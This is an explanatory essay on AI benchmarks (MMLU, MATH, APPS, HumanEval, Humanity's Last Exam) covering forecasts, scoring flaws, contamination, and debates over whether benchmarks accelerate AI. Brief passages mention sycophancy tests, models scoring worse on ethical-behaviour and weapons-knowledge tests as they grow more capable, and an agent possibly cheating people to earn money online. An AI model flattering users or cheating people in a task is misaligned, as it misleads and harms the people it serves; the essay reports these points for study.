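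The winning MATH score came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% with a tool that let it write and run Python code, but the contest did not accept scores obtained with calculators. The competitions behind many of the problems forbid them, and so did the trial with the students. The restriction is sensible because a model with a computer can sometimes solve an AIME problem by trying a thousand possible answers, which shows only that it can write a short program. However, the restriction was easy to miss, since the main rules did not mention it and Steinhardt himself had listed a calculator among the possible improvements, with about even odds that somebody would try one.

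### Forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The 2021 forecasters expected MATH scores of 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models had passed both by June 2023. In mid-2022, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were 83% and 88% for the same two years. By 2025 the best models scored above 97% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 MATH problems. That isn't quite the same test, but it leaves little doubt that models had again beaten the forecasts and that MATH was close to saturation.

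Metaculus forecasts were much more accurate for MMLU. The median forecasts were 88% for 2024 and 93% for 2025. Gemini Ultra had scored two points above the first figure, and o3 almost exactly matched the second.

A larger tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), put similar questions to 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with strong records of prediction. They made forecasts, debated them and then revised them. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. That round began around the time of Minerva's release, and some of the AI experts may have done better just because they had already heard about it.

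The final forecasts were still too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reviews the 38 questions with known outcomes, the participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY score reached (a reading test) | 43.5 | 20.1 |
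| AI performs at gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so this doesn't show that experts are better forecasters overall. Nor were the groups cautious about technology in general, since both expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. People's accuracy on these questions also had almost no connection with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was, and predicting the MATH scores correctly doesn't show that someone has good judgement about the end of the century.

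### APPS and its test cases

APPS does for programming roughly what MATH does for mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, and put half of them in the test set. A typical description is nearly 300 words long, and the model has to answer it with a working program in the language Python. There are three levels:

- Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text, suit people with a year or two of experience.
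- Interview problems resemble the questions that companies ask job applicants.
- Competition problems come from the level of the hardest school and university contests.

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution is a poor way to check whether it is correct. The group tried one standard measure of textual similarity and found that scores rose on harder problems, even though the models solved fewer of them. They therefore ran each program on test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Problems in the test set have an average of 21.2 test cases each.

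There are two ways to turn the results into a score. The test case average is the share of cases a program passes, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy counts only programs that pass every case:

strict accuracy = problems with every test case passed / all problems

A program that handles ordinary inputs but crashes on an empty list might pass 19 of 20 test cases, scoring 95% on the first measure and zero on the second. In practice, GPT-Neo, an openly available model with 2.7 billion parameters, passed 14.7% of the test cases on introductory problems but fully solved only 3.9% of the problems. No model solved any competition problems. GPT-3, which unlike the others had no extra training on APPS, solved three of the 5,000 problems, and about 59% of its introductory programs had syntax errors that stopped them from running.

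Partial credit was useful when models could do little, because it showed differences between them that strict accuracy missed. But users want software that works, and the group expected researchers to drop partial credit once models became good enough.

Strict accuracy is also flawed, because it can count a wrong program as correct when a problem has few test cases. Some problems have only two, and if the answer is always "yes" or "no", a random guess will get both right a quarter of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 12 problems with two test cases that GPT-Neo appeared to have solved, and found that eight of the programs were wrong. Of six apparent successes on problems with three test cases, one was wrong.

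The paper nevertheless gives a false-positive rate of under 1%, and the arithmetic is correct. There were 890 problems with two test cases. GPT-Neo truly solved four, which leaves 886 that it failed, and 8 of those 886 failures slipped through:

8 / 886 ≈ 0.9%

This is the chance that a wrong program passes. Readers of a score usually want the reverse, the chance that a passing program is wrong, which for these problems was 8 / 12, or 67%. The two figures differ so much because GPT-Neo failed nearly every problem, so even if only a small share of its wrong programs passed, they could outnumber its correct ones. Its strict accuracy over the whole test set was 1.12%, or about 56 problems. About a third of the test problems had only two or three test cases. If nine of the 56 successes were false, and there were no errors among problems with four or more cases, the true figure was nearer 0.94%.

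### Codex and later programming tests

OpenAI soon tested Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on public code, on APPS. It solved 4.14% of introductory problems at the first attempt, barely more than GPT-Neo. With five attempts per problem it solved 9.65%, against GPT-Neo's 5.5%, and with a thousand it solved 25%. With that many attempts the model could produce a correct program by luck, but a user would still need a way to find it among the rest. More attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will pass when a problem has few test cases.

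The paper that introduced Codex also introduced HumanEval, OpenAI's own set of short Python exercises, which companies came to use more often than APPS to advertise a model's programming ability. HumanEval was easier than APPS, and scores on it rose sooner. The MATH paper had said in 2021 that, if models kept growing, HumanEval would be solved once they had grown by a few more orders of magnitude. Companies announcing new models had an obvious reason to prefer a test that showed progress, though convenience probably mattered too.

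Both tests are more like exams than a programmer's job. The model gets a complete description of a small task and starts from an empty page or a few lines of code, whereas working programmers spend much of their time changing large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, a later benchmark that companies adopted for their announcements, is closer to this work. The model has to repair a problem in a real software project that someone reported on GitHub, the code-sharing site. In their survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, Pujar, Ceka and colleagues (2025) note that language models at first had only limited success with such repairs. The large improvement came with models trained to reason at length and with agents, systems that let a model plan, run code, read the error messages and try again. An APPS score from a single attempt doesn't measure most of that process. Even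 so, Pujar and colleagues found that researchers still concentrate on a few popular code-writing benchmarks, which limits what they can learn about the rest of a programmer's work.

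## Whether the benchmarks helped speed up AI development

In 2022, a year after APPS came out, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside argued in a series of online essays that safety research should improve safety relative to general capabilities. These are broad abilities, such as reasoning and planning, that make a model better at almost everything. They also warned against capabilities externalities, the side effects of safety research that make AI systems more capable in general and so bring dangerous systems closer.

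In an example from image recognition, Hendrycks and Woodside noted that classifiers that label ordinary pictures more accurately also tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar ones, so a researcher can improve anomaly detection by building a better classifier. The two wanted methods that detect more anomalies than a classifier's accuracy would predict. According to their trend line, even a perfect classifier would give an unfamiliar picture a higher anomaly score than a familiar one only about 88% of the time.

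MMLU, MATH and APPS do badly by this standard, because knowledge, mathematical reasoning and programming are all general capabilities. But a benchmark doesn't improve a model by itself, so any harm depends on how developers use it. Hendrycks and Woodside expected a new metric to direct much effort towards whatever it measures. They meant this as a reason to create safety metrics, but it applies equally to a mathematics test. Developers could train on the benchmark's problems, compete for the highest score, or use the scores to decide which methods to keep.

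### Solved problems as training data

The evidence is clearest for MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues released 7,500 of its problems for training, each with a written solution. They added AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), 23 gigabytes of more routine exercises meant to teach models the fundamentals. More than 100,000 of these came from Khan Academy, a free teaching site, and the group wrote 100 scripts to generate about five million more. Their stated purpose was to help research and "increase accuracy on MATH".

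AMPS did help a little. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4% after training on AMPS and then on MATH, while a GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters scored 5.2% after training on MATH alone. The group concluded that AMPS was worth about as much as a 130-fold increase in size. That sounds enormous, but size hardly affected MATH scores at the time. Their GPT-2 models gained about 1.28 points for each tenfold increase, and at that rate a 130-fold increase is worth

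1.28 × log₁₀ 130 ≈ 2.7 points

MATH's written solutions added less. When the group trained its best model on final answers only, the model's score fell from 6.9% to 6.3%. The first big jump on MATH came from Minerva, a much larger model that Google trained on scientific papers and web pages.

MATH's 7,500 solved training problems seem to have mattered for longer. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, recalled in 2024 that when he tested GPT-4 before its release, it put its final answers in a box, as MATH requires. Hendrycks thought companies were training on the solved problems and saw nothing wrong with that. He estimated that recreating them would cost "several million dollars". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 confirms that the company mixed in problems from MATH's training set to improve the model's mathematical reasoning, though they made up a tiny fraction of its training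 data. In 2023 OpenAI researchers also moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training data for an experiment on checking solutions step by step. They kept the other 500 for scoring, and these became MATH-500.

Problems like these also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check the final answer and reward the model without a human grader. OpenAI has not said which problems it used to train o1.

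Several million dollars is not much for a leading AI company, so the free problems probably saved OpenAI some money and perhaps a few months. They may have helped universities and small companies more. APPS supplied another 5,000 training problems, while MMLU offered almost nothing to train on.

### Scores as targets and as feedback

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post by Hendrycks's collaborators about a study they wrote with him, describes benchmarks as a way to judge models that makes researchers compete. The effort Google put into Gemini Ultra's MMLU score suggests that companies cared about winning too.

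A higher score doesn't always mean a better model. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who optimise for leaderboards to students cramming for an exam. If scores rise mostly because models memorise answers, the benchmark measures ability poorly and does little to speed up AI development, since those answers are no use for anything else. It would speed up development only if developers trying to raise their scores found methods that also work on other tasks.

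Hendrycks thinks the leading companies' gains are mostly real. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the data company Scale AI once wrote its own version of an arithmetic benchmark to see whose scores would fall. A few models' scores did, but most held up. Real gains make it a little more plausible that the benchmarks helped speed up AI development.

Scores can also help developers choose between methods, and Hendrycks and colleagues used MATH this way. When they added about three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum to the AMPS training data, a small model's score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, and they judged AMPS alone to be better training material. A company that makes many such comparisons needs a quick test with clear answers, and both MMLU and MATH provide one.

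But companies could have built their own tests. OpenAI published HumanEval within months of APPS, and companies came to prefer it. MMLU would also have been easy to replace, since Hendrycks says his group assembled the questions in only about a month. MATH would have cost more to replace. If companies would have built equivalents anyway, the three benchmarks did less to speed up AI. They also did less to inform the public, unless the companies would have kept their results private.

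Hendrycks attributes most of the progress to computing power and data. He said in 2024 that his group had found a correlation of about 95% between the benchmark performance of openly available models and the computing power used to train them, despite differences in training methods. If he is right, using a benchmark to pick a better method can't have made much difference. Good scores could still speed up progress by attracting investment in more chips, but there is no good estimate of how much investment MMLU scores have attracted.

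### Whether small accelerations add up

Some safety researchers think even a small acceleration is dangerous. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, is about capabilities research in general, but its argument also applies to benchmarks. The essay argues that progress grows roughly exponentially at first, so a small early step can bring a catastrophe much closer. It rejects the excuse that somebody else would soon have done the same work, because the accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned that way. It also argues that money and prestige already favour capabilities research, so people should demand overwhelming evidence before accepting that such research helps safety.

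Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that exponential growth doesn't have this effect. Suppose capabilities double every year and a researcher raises them by 1%. Every later milestone then arrives earlier by

log₂ 1.01 ≈ 0.014 years ≈ 5 days

The gain is five days whether the researcher makes the improvement now or in ten years. It equals the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and it doesn't compound.

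Shah is right about exponential growth, but an early push matters more if growth is faster than exponential. In a simple model where the rate of growth is proportional to the square of current capabilities, a 1% improvement removes about 1% of the time left before capabilities become infinite. That is 36 days if ten years remain, but less than four days if one year remains. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress, which neither side had measured.

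Shah also disputed the point about incentives. In his experience, safety researchers felt uneasy about advancing capabilities, and their peers pressured them not to. This is probably more true of specialist safety teams than of university labs seeking citations.

### What the information is worth

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued for publishing more about what models can do. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he estimated that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development, though he called this a "wild guess". He argued that developers who underestimate a model will take too few precautions, and that governments are more likely to act when they can see what AI can do. People who work with models every day already have a good idea of their abilities, so published results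 mostly inform everyone else.

He also thought that some of the acceleration would reverse itself, because early investment uses up easy improvements that developers would otherwise make later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, by improving agents, would slow it by half a day later. He valued a later day about twice as highly for technical safety work, because researchers would have more powerful systems to study. Counting a day now as 1, the net effect is

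−1 + (0.5 × 2) = 0

He considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days a reasonable guess for the later delay, so the total could range from −1 to +0.8. He was also writing about agents, which he regarded as an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. The total is probably worse for MMLU and MATH, which mostly drew attention to larger models and better training.

MMLU and MATH did bring some of the benefits he describes. Steinhardt's forecasting contest depended on both, and forecasters learned from the results that they had been too cautious. It is less clear that the scores helped governments, since a regulator can't determine which precaution to require from an average over 57 school and professional subjects.

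In 2023 Open Philanthropy asked a wider group about the same trade-off before it invited proposals for tests of AI agents. The official in charge wrote to 47 senior people who worked on catastrophic risk from AI. She told them she expected the tests to bring superhuman AI closer, and asked whether funding them would be good or bad overall. Thirty people replied:

- 25 thought it would be good or leaned that way.
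- One leaned towards thinking it would be bad.
- Four had no idea.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the replies weren't anonymous and went to someone with a lot of influence over funding in the field. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four who said they had no idea, feared that tests would create a false sense of security and saw no workable plan for what to do once the tests revealed dangerous abilities. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, went ahead. It reports that developers or outside testers have used several of the resulting benchmarks to check leading models before release.

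Nobody has measured the net effect of MMLU, MATH and APPS on the speed or safety of AI development, because that would require knowing what companies would have done without them. Companies could easily have replaced the benchmarks, which suggests that the acceleration was small, but this conclusion also rests on assumptions about what would have happened without them.

### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

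Researchers have also used MMLU and MATH to check whether safety benchmarks measure something other than general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting a general improvement in AI as progress on safety. Hendrycks was one of the authors, most of whom worked at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit he directs.

They first gave each model a single capabilities score based on twelve benchmarks. Besides MMLU and MATH, these included LogiQA for logic, MedQA for medicine, GSM8K for school arithmetic and ARC Challenge for school science. PIQA, HellaSwag, Winogrande and COPA test common sense. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and BBH is a mixture of hard tasks.

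The group rescaled the results so that each benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most:

capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. Together they give a single score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, scored 4.85, while a very small version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56.

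Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The researchers adjusted the safety benchmarks where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score (%) |
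|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Predicting moral judgements | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in adventure games | −49.9 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |

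For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that around half of safety benchmarks had a high correlation.

One of these was ETHICS, the dataset that had led Hendrycks to MMLU. Its high correlation suggests that it mostly measures whether a model knows what people consider wrong, which more capable models know better. But more capable models tended to do worse on the two tests of behaviour at the bottom of the table. High scores on MMLU's law and morality questions, which its creators had called crucial for alignment, are therefore probably weak evidence that a model will act on what it knows.

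Whether a test measures safety can also depend on how it is scored. Ren and colleagues used MMLU questions to test calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%.

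A reader of the post objected that newer models may be both more capable and better trained for safety, which would produce a correlation even if neither caused the other. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the models chosen and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for finding problems that larger models won't solve. A safety property that correlates highly with capabilities can still be important, but ordinary progress is likely to improve it anyway, so safety researchers may do more good elsewhere.

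### Tests that developers should fail, and a last exam

The post also distinguishes between diagnostic benchmarks, which show whether a model has reached a threshold, and "hill-climbing" benchmarks, whose scores researchers try to raise. MMLU and MATH were hill-climbing benchmarks from the start, because their makers urged researchers to improve the scores.

By 2024 Hendrycks was also working on tests whose scores he did not want developers to raise. He told The Cognitive Revolution that scores on his virology test should stay low because a model that did well might help someone make a biological weapon. He was also wary of a proposed benchmark in which an agent would try to make money online, since the easiest way to do that might be to cheat people. Keeping such scores low takes deliberate effort, as *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reports that models became less safe on WMDP,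 a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, as their general ability rose.

In the same interview, however, Hendrycks described a new general exam, Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety was preparing with Scale AI as a successor to MMLU and MATH. The two organizations would ask experts around the world for one or a few very hard questions each, and offer between $500,000 and $1 million in prizes. A question would qualify only if it was difficult for existing models and other experts. Hendrycks expected models to score between 0 and 10% at first. He also planned to keep some questions private, so that a company that had trained on the public ones would risk being caught.

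The finished exam has 2,500 questions, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), an article about a deliberately simple counterpart to it. Hendrycks had wanted a large exam because GPQA has only about 500 questions, so chance can move a score by around five points.

He had also wondered how many of GPQA's answers were wrong, and his own exam soon had the same problem. In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for scientists, estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Scale AI made its own check and put the error rate at 18%. Part of the cause may be the way the organisers selected questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer appears to fail, so the question looks hard. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key, and models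 fail all of those and a fifth of the other 95. The share of wrong answers among the questions that pass the filter is then

5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

Expert review should catch some of these, but reviewers can miss errors in a question chosen because few people know the answer.

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam with HLE-Diamond in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test, alongside MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on the new version with 68%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. Both models scored 78% on the half that tests reasoning, but 58% and 50% respectively on the half that tests knowledge. GPT-3 had shown nearly the opposite pattern on MMLU in 2020, when most of its weakest subjects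 required calculation.
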